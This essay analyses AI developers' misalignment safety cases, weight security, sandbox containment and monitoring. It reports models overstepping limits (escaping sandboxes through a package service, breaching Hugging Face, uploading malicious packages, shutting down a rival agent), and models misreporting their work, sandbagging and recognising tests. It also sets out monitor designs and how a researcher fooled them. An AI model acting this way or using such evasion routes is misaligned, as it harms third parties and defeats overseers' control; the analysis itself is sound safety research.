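The three kinds of misalignment need different defences. Known misalignment certainly occurs, so Anthropic has to show that it does little harm and that safeguards catch most of what remains. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies almost entirely on the probability being very low. thezvi accepts the breakdown as true by definition but doubts its usefulness, because nobody knows how to measure its terms.

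### Claim 1: strong covert capabilities are unlikely

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and control it. Testers examined whether models could reason without writing the reasoning down, leave incriminating details out of their chain of thought, disguise their actions, and misbehave only on selected occasions. The models did poorly at these tasks.

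A model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests and do badly on purpose. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but has little faith in this evidence, though evidence from the models' internals offers some reassurance. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly with scale. In the pilot, skill at planting flaws only in unaudited work had risen sharply from one model to the next, which is a reason to take the possibility of sudden change seriously.

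### Claim 2: expected harm from known misalignment is low

Mythos 5's known misalignment is not trivial. In tests, the model misled evaluators and users about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. The Japanese trade press report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, from ITmedia, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

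Anthropic argues that such behaviour serves the model's assigned task and that there is no evidence of a hidden aim. It makes an exception for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which is hard to detect. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

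Anthropic's closer analysis of its own incidents, published in September, supports half of this argument. In every incident, Claude was still trying to solve its exercise, which was to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. It did not coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. But Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

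A model therefore does not need a hidden aim to cause serious harm. Anthropic concluded that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures can be. This matters directly for Claim 2, which is about expected harm. None of the incidents came near a catastrophe, so the claim still holds, but with less room for error. thezvi objects more broadly that Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intended harm, whereas most of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do.

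### Claim 3: unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely

Anthropic gives four arguments that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Taken alone, two would make it "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that their weaknesses differ.

Anthropic's experience with earlier models is one of the two stronger arguments. Those models came from similar training and showed no severe pervasive misalignment, so Mythos 5 and Model 2 probably lack it too. How similar these two models are depends on the measure. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of ability, which thezvi equates to about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Research skill matters more here because several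 of the pathways involve research.

Anthropic has also trained models to be misaligned on purpose. It argues that ordinary training would not produce misalignment on that scale, and that the resulting behaviour was easy to notice anyway. The Hugging Face incident made the company less confident of this. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports a later experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 of Anthropic's real reinforcement learning environments, or training tasks, that it could cheat on. In simulations the model then tried to escape its sandbox, attack internal systems and alter its own reward function. The same model before this training, and Anthropic's released models, did not behave as dangerously. The misbehaviour was visible, as Anthropic's argument predicts, but it came from real training tasks, which counts against the claim about ordinary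 training, even if nobody would normally use such tasks in this concentration.

The argument from the training process is one of the two weaker ones because Anthropic's own records show faults in that process. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to review them. According to ITmedia, more than 10% of those in use allowed reward hacking, contained broken tasks or had faulty settings. Anthropic had also exposed models' reasoning to graders during training. Outsiders can hardly judge whether faults on this scale could produce pervasive misalignment, and the evidence seems to support little more than "somewhat unlikely".

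The remaining argument is that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a broad set of behavioural tests and audits, would probably have found the problem. Anthropic says it has stress-tested the assessment and that its models are unlikely to have learned to do well on it specifically. It asked a Claude model to review the argument and published the criticisms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data, so a model may pass them only because it has seen them before. Anthropic accepted that the criticism was fair.

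The September analysis is further evidence against relying on the assessment. Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. The auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and had no solution within its permitted scope. This omission weakens Claim 3 only slightly, because the behaviour appeared in an unusual setting, but it matters more for Claim 4.

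### Claim 4: expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low

Anthropic reuses its Claim 3 arguments here, but with less confidence because rare behaviour is easier to miss. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. This is an inability argument, so it will weaken as models improve.

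thezvi finds the case thin, because most of it amounts to saying that Anthropic's experience suggests as much, but still thinks the claim is probably true. Anthropic concedes that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The cybersecurity incidents fit that description in part, since Anthropic found their severity only after the event. It had described milder forms of the same behaviour before, though, and regards the incidents as severe cases of known misalignment rather than a new kind.

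Context-dependent misalignment might also become more common while a model is in use. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this risk will grow as developers give models persistent memory, access to more of the company's context, and the ability to keep learning. If one copy of a model could pass its misalignment to others in this way, testing a fresh copy would not be enough to establish how common the problem was among deployed copies. Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Mythos was the only company risk report that had discussed this explicitly.

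### Claims 5 and 6: safeguards would probably limit the harm

For most harm inside the company, Anthropic's argument for Claim 5 has four steps. A misaligned model would make several attempts, many of these would fall where monitors can see them, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then prevent or reverse the damage. Even if each step had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold only

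0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

of the time. That is compatible with "likely", but it leaves a substantial share of the harm unmitigated.

The cybersecurity tests give reason to doubt the detection step. Anthropic noticed the incidents only when it searched old transcripts after learning of OpenAI's incidents. Its July search missed a fourth incident, from January, which was discovered in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. These were test runs rather than ordinary work by staff, so they do not measure the monitoring on which Claim 5 mainly relies. They do show that a developer can hold evidence of an attack for months without knowing it.

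thezvi raises another difficulty with detection: staff already see and tolerate some misalignment, and the dangerous kind might not look different enough to stand out.

Sandbagging and irreversible harm need separate arguments. Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that staff may notice it over time. thezvi accepts this for deliberate sandbagging but not for poor work caused by a lack of motivation. The irreversible threats are a model copying its own weights out of the company or continuing to run inside it without authorisation. A single success could be enough, so the model's need for repeated attempts offers less protection. Anthropic expects to catch and contain either, but thezvi found no convincing reason to think that an escape by Model 2 would do little harm. Anthropic claims only that customer use is less likely than internal use to cause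 catastrophic harm, and that such harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

Claim 6 is weaker still. If a model has severe pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, it has already got past the tests and monitors that should have revealed it. Thezvi rejects the claim for this reason. Anthropic does not rely much on it, and instead uses Claim 3 to argue that the situation is improbable.

### Claims 7 and 8: the threats outside the main argument

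Claim 7 is needed because the first six claims barely cover harm through other routes. Anthropic considers its threat modelling sufficient mostly because it searched carefully and found only these pathways. They correspond to the pilot's nine, except that they leave out the leaking of company secrets, which was judged the least well protected in the pilot.

thezvi disagrees with Claim 7 outright. If a developer thinks of eight dangers and prepares for each, its success against them is poor evidence about a danger it did not think of. The list would be more informative if it worked like a held-out test, with threats that the developer had not prepared for. The cybersecurity incidents illustrate the problem, since breaking into unrelated companies to finish an exercise does not fit neatly into any of the eight pathways.

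Claim 8 concerns misalignment that a person or another model deliberately inserts, for instance by poisoning training data. Anthropic argues that inserting a capable backdoor without being caught would be difficult, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe this way. The argument about motive is weaker, because one person with such a motive could be enough.

### Evaluation awareness

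All the behavioural evidence is weaker if models can recognise a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models did so in some scenarios and changed their behaviour. The company says that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its methods of measuring this are imperfect. The models may also understand Anthropic's monitoring better than the company thinks, in which case a model might find gaps in it.

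Evaluation awareness can also make a test of ability unreliable. A model might underperform to avoid behaving dishonestly, to improve its chances of being deployed, or to reduce the monitoring it faces. This is a particular problem for Claim 1 because a test of covert capability usually requires the model to deceive someone. A low score may mean that the model cannot deceive, is unwilling to, or is successfully deceiving the evaluators.

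Anthropic holds that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment, and that may be true for most models. But thezvi argues that the damage is much greater for a dangerously misaligned model, the kind the assessment is meant to find, because such a model has the most reason to behave well when it recognises a test.

The cybersecurity incidents show a different problem, a model treating real systems as a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic took this largely at face value in July, but in September it withdrew its strong claims about what the model had believed. Researchers had shown individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. They had also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, then rerun the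 model from that point. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

How often a model writes that it is in a test is therefore an unreliable measure of whether it has recognised one. The measure can miss a model that recognises a test without writing so, and can mislead when a model has reasoned its way to a convenient belief.

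Test results are hard to interpret for the same reason. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing about 30% of the time, but they always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated. The 30% might mean that they would attack real systems about that often, or that they recognised a harmless exercise. The comparison still suggests an improvement, but neither figure can be used to estimate how the models would behave in deployment.

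### Which claims are load-bearing

Claim 1 supports more of the case than any other claim, although it does not appear in the risk formula. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is reassuring only if severe misalignment in them would have been visible. The same is true of the alignment assessment and, to a large extent, of the monitoring. Anthropic accepts that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too.

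A simple calculation with invented figures shows how strong this dependence can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, and that it has to pass two checks. An aligned model always passes both. A misaligned model without covert capabilities passes each check 20% of the time, independently, while one with covert capabilities always passes. If no misaligned model has covert capabilities, passing both checks reduces the chance of misalignment to

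(0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.4%.

The chance is about 1.5% if one misaligned model in ten has them, and about 5.5% if half do. In the second case, the two checks together reduce the original risk by slightly less than half.

The calculation depends on how common covert capabilities are among misaligned models, while Claim 1 is about how likely they are in Anthropic's models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that a model may need strong covert capabilities for coherent misaligned goals to survive training. If so, covert capabilities could be rare in general but common among models with such goals, which matter most. It also argues that current capability tests and auditing games, in which a team tries to find a problem that others have planted in a model, do not strongly support claims that an assessment would have found a dangerous trait.

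The safety case depends heavily on Claim 3, because Claim 6 offers little protection if Claim 3 is wrong. It also relies heavily on Claim 5 for context-dependent misalignment, whose probability is the hardest to establish. Claim 7 is necessary for any conclusion about the total risk. Claim 6 could be dropped with little effect, because if Claim 3 holds, the risk from pervasive misalignment is small even if safeguards prevent none of the harm.

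### Why the rating rose

Anthropic rated the risk as very low in February 2026. In April, its report on Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. The Mythos 5 system card originally rated it "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In August the rating rose to low.

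The company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. It still thought the evidence could plausibly support "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The Next Web, citing Claude's review, reports that senior staff argued on both sides. The change therefore reflects more doubt about the argument, not a new estimate of how much harm the models would do.

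"Low" would have been the right rating even without this extra caution, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts. thezvi makes this point and agrees with the final rating, but disputes several of the claims that support it.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its feedback. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed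 that the risk is low.

Such a verdict gives only limited support to a safety case, because a reviewer can agree with a risk rating without accepting the developer's argument for it. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating R&D was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. A survey of staff was small and loosely worded, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

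METR's next review, published on 5 November, covers the R&D section of the August report rather than the misalignment section. METR had much wider access this time, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, though with less confidence than before.

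Thresholds determine when a developer has to do more, so a disagreement about one matters even when both sides accept the overall rating. An outsider could hardly have settled this disagreement from the published report, because the evidence is about how fast work is going inside the company. No review with comparable access has yet tested the misalignment claims as a whole.

To examine one part of that argument, a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) still concluded that this would be very hard for current models, because monitors able to read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once. That conclusion depends on models being unable to plan without leaving such notes, so it also depends on Claim 1.

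In a further investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, METR has access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The investigation could test Claims 2 and 4 better than another reading of the report, because METR can look for misbehaviour that Anthropic did not select.

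Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. The argument in the August report does not cover Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, which came out after its cut-off date.

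## Security evidence: protecting the model and confining it

Developers use the word "security" both for keeping people from stealing a model's weights and for containment, which limits what a running model can reach. Weight protection supports the claim that every copy of the model runs behind the developer's filters and monitors. Containment supports the claim that a model will fail if it tries to get into a system it should not. Both apply to one of the threats in Anthropic's August report, a model that copies its own weights out of the company.

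Neither claim assumes that the model is aligned, which is the main merit of security evidence. A network with no route to the internet still has none if the model's good behavior is deceptive.

### RAND's five levels

The usual yardstick for weight security comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts on information security and AI, then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop. The report describes 38 distinct routes of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

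| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds | Testing | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions | Not specified | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Sound security across the whole organisation, few and monitored copies of the weights | Basic attacks by a red team | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy | Continuous attempts to break in, including by an elite outside team that can see designs and code | 2 |
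| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights during use | Manual and automated attempts to take the weights out | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | Active search for unknown flaws | 8 |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. A first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

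The levels rest on expert judgement, not measured results. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that meets SL3 has therefore adopted measures that experts expect to work against criminals and insiders, but it still has to show that those measures work in its own systems.

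A safety case has to account for every copy of the model's weights and every route to those copies. Testing the main storage system covers only part of this, because if a researcher keeps a second copy on a poorly protected machine, a thief can take that one instead.

Limits on outgoing data are easier to argue for, because frontier models are large and RAND puts their weights in the terabytes. Suppose that a model occupies 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, and that hardware caps all outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second. Copying the weights out would take at least

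2,000,000 / 1 = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days,

which gives the developer about three weeks to notice. The argument fails if the thief can compress the weights or find a route without a cap. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them very useful and cheap, and others thought them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work.

### Stated controls and tested controls

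Outsiders can't easily tell which security level a developer meets. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker can offer only a personal estimate, noting that companies do not state their level publicly. Most of what developers publish is a list of controls.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company encrypts the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit. People who want access need more than one form of identification and the approval of several colleagues, and the company logs what they do. OpenAI also says its security programme is aligned with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. In these evaluations, an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls operated as described over a period of time.

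An audit like that is useful because it can reveal that a stated control was never put in place. But the auditor isn't trying to steal the weights. Every login might require two approvals, as the company says, while a flaw in the approval software lets an attacker skip both. To test the control, OpenAI would need to have a capable team attack it and then report what the team tried and how far it got. According to the framework, independent assessments confirm that the company's protections are effective, but readers can't judge from that statement how thorough the assessments were.

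According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were running autonomous agents at a scale its older controls were not designed for. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge what meeting them proves.

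Anthropic had reason to harden its security. In an early version of its April report on Mythos Preview, it acknowledged errors in its security, training, monitoring and evaluation processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but considered the same standard of rigour insufficient for more capable ones. It released Mythos 5 about two months later. A safety case for Mythos 5 therefore needs evidence that the hardening fixed those errors, and a list of new controls is only part of that evidence.

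Even perfect protection of the weights would leave the techniques used to build the model exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways such techniques could leak, some of which need only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. These leaks matter less to a single model's safety case than theft of the weights, because a rival who learns a technique still has to train a model with it.

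### How developers confine a running model

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a developer runs the commands that a model issues. A container, one common form, separates a program from others on the same machine but shares the core of that machine's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so a program inside usually has to get through more barriers to reach the real machine. Network rules determine which other machines the sandbox can contact, and permissions determine what the model may do on them, such as reading a file but not changing it.

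Developers can check containment by inspecting the settings or by attacking it, and they increasingly use their own strongest models for the attack. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, and it now asks outside evaluators to do something similar before each series of tests. The model first examines the configuration for flaws and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the trial closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

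A strong model is a sensible tester, because it is the thing that the sandbox has to hold. It may hold back on purpose, as the first section explained, and even an honest failure to escape proves less than it seems to. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. With 95% confidence, its chance of escaping on any one attempt is below about 0.3%. But developers run cybersecurity evaluations many thousands of times, and at a rate of 0.3%, 10,000 runs would produce

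10,000 × 0.003 = 30 escapes.

The developer therefore needs either far more attempts or a design in which one escape from the sandbox gives no further access. The calculation also assumes that each run starts without knowledge from other runs. If one agent can tell the others about a hole in the sandbox, they can all use it.

### The Hugging Face incident

That happened at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities, so it was relying mainly on containment.

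The sandboxes in the test had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that could fetch material from outside. This arrangement relied on the service only delivering packages and on agents in separate runs working separately. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), neither condition held. The agents used the service as a message board to share what they learned, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

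Once outside, the agents looked for answers to the test. They got into Hugging Face using login credentials that other people had left exposed online, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also targeted OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained full administrator access to a research cluster and reached secrets that the company kept in the cloud. The agents were after test answers, but someone trying to steal weights would want this kind of access, so the incident is also a warning about weight protection.

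OpenAI had seen the boundary fail before. In May, agents in training runs had left messages in the package service, and some had used it to get online. An internal team noticed this. On 27 June an alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the service to pass messages and move around the network, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They blocked the flaw that had allowed this, removed the shared credential from new work and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

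OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Axios took up this point in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Stack, a technology news site, cites a *Financial Times* report that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such an incident. The events of 5 July offer a more useful lesson for a safety case. OpenAI treated the compromise as a fault to repair, but it was also evidence that the models could defeat the sandbox. The claim that the sandbox would hold them therefore needed new evidence before the tests resumed.

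Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, also criticized the design, telling The Stack that the agents did not need the caching proxy they could reach. The tasks gave the agents more reason to try to get past the boundary. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer can therefore reduce the incentive to break containment by checking that its test tasks have legitimate solutions.

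OpenAI now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code. It isolates the network separately at the sandbox and at the wider cluster, and is adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network rules. It also removed the package service from the research environment in question. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it designed the new controls so that breaking one program or supporting service would not by itself open a way to the internet. This addresses the fault in the old arrangement, which also had several controls but included a package service that offered a way around them.

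OpenAI was still making many of these changes when it described them in August. It kept a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next model, paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches that threshold, regardless of release plans. The August documents give a convincing account of the new design and plans to test it continuously, but they don't report the results of any attack on it.

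### The misconfigured Anthropic evaluations

In Anthropic's incidents, described in the previous section, the models did not need to escape, because the internet connection was open by mistake. An outside partner had built the tests, and runs of about 10 to 34 hours went ahead on the assumption that the environment was closed. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, so one model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

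Kovacs reports in the trade publication SecurityWeek that these incidents and similar ones at Meta all involved testing by Irregular, whose chief executive had co-written RAND's report on protecting weights. Expertise in keeping attackers out evidently did not guarantee that the test environment would confine the models.

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks evaluators to verify before every test that the sandbox can contact only the model's interface. They must also confirm that each task can be solved, and phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as factual claims that may be false. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts before they run.

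The company then searched recent transcripts from its internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model had broken through a sandbox to reach unauthorised outside resources, but it did find that models had used various misconfigurations. None of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. The result is mildly reassuring about the strength of the sandboxes, but less so about whether staff had configured them correctly. It also depends on how well the automated search recognises an escape, and an earlier search had missed one of the four incidents.

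Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the environments as intended. That is probably right, since the models only had to use an open connection. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection, but the agents still got out. Quickly trying to reach an outside website before each run would have exposed the fault in Anthropic's tests but not the one in OpenAI's. Testing the sandbox and its supporting services with a determined attack might have found the flaws at OpenAI, but it would not protect against someone leaving a connection open the following week. A containment claim therefore needs both checks, with the connection check repeated before every run.

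### What is available now

| Measure | Grade | Published support |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, approval by several people and access logs for weights | In use but unmeasured | OpenAI's description and general security audits |
| Blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default | In use but unmeasured | Anthropic's description |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk work | In use but unmeasured | OpenAI's description |
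| Two separate layers of network isolation | In use but unmeasured | OpenAI's description, with work still under way in August |
| Escape attempts by the developer's own models | In use but unmeasured | Descriptions of the method, without success rates |
| Narrow permissions for deployed agents | In use but unmeasured | General descriptions |
| Weight security against the most capable states | Prospective | RAND's benchmark and a draft standard |

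No published result yet shows how well any of these measures works in its present form. The July incidents come closest to a measurement of containment, but they involved arrangements that the developers have since changed. OpenAI and Anthropic could improve the grade without new techniques by publishing who attacked the current system, how many attempts the attackers made, how many succeeded and when the last test took place. They could do so without revealing the flaws the attackers found.

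### From closed training to working agents

Containment evidence is strongest for training, because a developer can cut a training run off from the internet and still train the model. It is hard to prove that nothing can get out, and one escape disproves the claim. OpenAI now bars high-risk research work from direct or indirect internet access and provides stored copies of web material when a task needs them. Other research work may fetch live pages only after a case-by-case review.

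A deployed agent needs access to other systems to be useful. For example, an agent that manages a customer's orders has to reach the order system, and one that fixes software has to change the code. A developer who deliberately grants this access can't claim that nothing can get out, and has to argue instead about how much damage the agent could do with it. The evidence is then a list of the systems the agent can reach, the actions it can take on each, and which of those actions staff could reverse. Permissions can still firmly limit some harms. An agent that can read customer records but not edit them cannot delete them, even if it tries, though it may be able to disclose them.

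Developers have published little of this inventory. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, lists questions the company had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic says it uses sandboxes or automatic checks for its staff's most autonomous agents. In August it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, so a safety case written then could not assume that every internal agent had the full set of protections.

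With wider access, a developer must also rely more on the model's behavior, which is why OpenAI gives alignment more weight at later stages. After the Hugging Face incident, the company tested its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. But this reduction comes at least partly from the model following instructions, and a model with a reason to ignore them might not show the same reduction. The result therefore lacks the main advantage of containment evidence, which is that it doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

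Containment also does not prevent harm that a model causes with access it is supposed to have. In May, agents in an OpenAI research workload reached the internet through a service that the company had provided for fetching web content. They found six Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed and used them to create a repository on the site. Neither this incident nor Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test involved a breach of containment, because the routes were open on purpose. A model that deliberately did poor work on safety research would likewise need only the files and tools that its job requires.

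## Monitoring evidence: what is watched, how fast and how well

An agent with permission to change code or read customer records can do harm without escaping its sandbox. To limit that harm, its developer has to notice what the agent is doing and step in. Monitoring can also reveal that a sandbox has failed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, and by November 2026 it was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings.

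A monitor is often a second AI model that reads what the agent wrote and did, but it can also be a small classifier or a rule about network traffic. Misalignment monitoring checks for misbehaviour by the model itself, while other tools screen users' requests for misuse.

### Four quantities

A claim about monitoring needs four quantities behind it:

- Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that the monitor examines.
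- Recall is the share of truly harmful events that the monitor flags, among those it examines.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the monitor flags.
- Delay is the time between the start of the harmful activity and a response that stops it. It has to be compared with the time the harm takes.

Coverage, recall and delay combine roughly as a product:

share of harmful events stopped = coverage × recall × share of flagged events that staff can stop in time

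Suppose a monitor covers 90% of activity and flags 80% of the harmful events in it, and staff can respond in time to half of those. The developer then stops

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%

of harmful events. A developer that published only the recall of 80% would give readers far too good an impression.

The false-alarm rate limits the other three quantities, although it does not appear in the product, because staff can investigate only so many alarms. If a monitor raises too many false alarms, staff have to monitor less activity, make the monitor less sensitive or leave alarms waiting.

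The detection delay that a safety case can tolerate depends on the threat. An agent can leak a secret in a single message, whereas copying a large model's weights over a capped connection can take weeks. An alarm after half an hour would be too late to prevent the leak but would leave plenty of time to interrupt the copying.

### OpenAI's system, layer by layer

In March 2026 OpenAI reviewed the work of its internal coding agents only after each session ended. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agent's actions and reasoning within 30 minutes, and that people then looked at the suspicious cases. This kind of review cannot prevent harm during a session, and agents can run for many hours, up to 34 in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

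The Hugging Face incident exposed a more basic gap. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, it began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The monitors' recall made no difference because they covered none of the activity that mattered.

OpenAI extended its monitoring in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This overhead helps explain the four-layer design OpenAI published on 29 October, which starts with checks that need little computing power and uses more demanding ones only for the cases that remain.

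Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in the model's internal computations. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms. It is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also forwards a random 5% of the activity they do not flag.

Layer 1 is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

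This reviewer checks frontier reinforcement learning runs and OpenAI's internal use of Codex directly, without the probes screening them first. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. In these cases the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. A turn can last a long time if the agent keeps working, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

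In Layer 2, an investigating agent examines anything the reviewer flags. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator to find security cases that need someone to intervene and another to find alignment-related behaviour worth studying.

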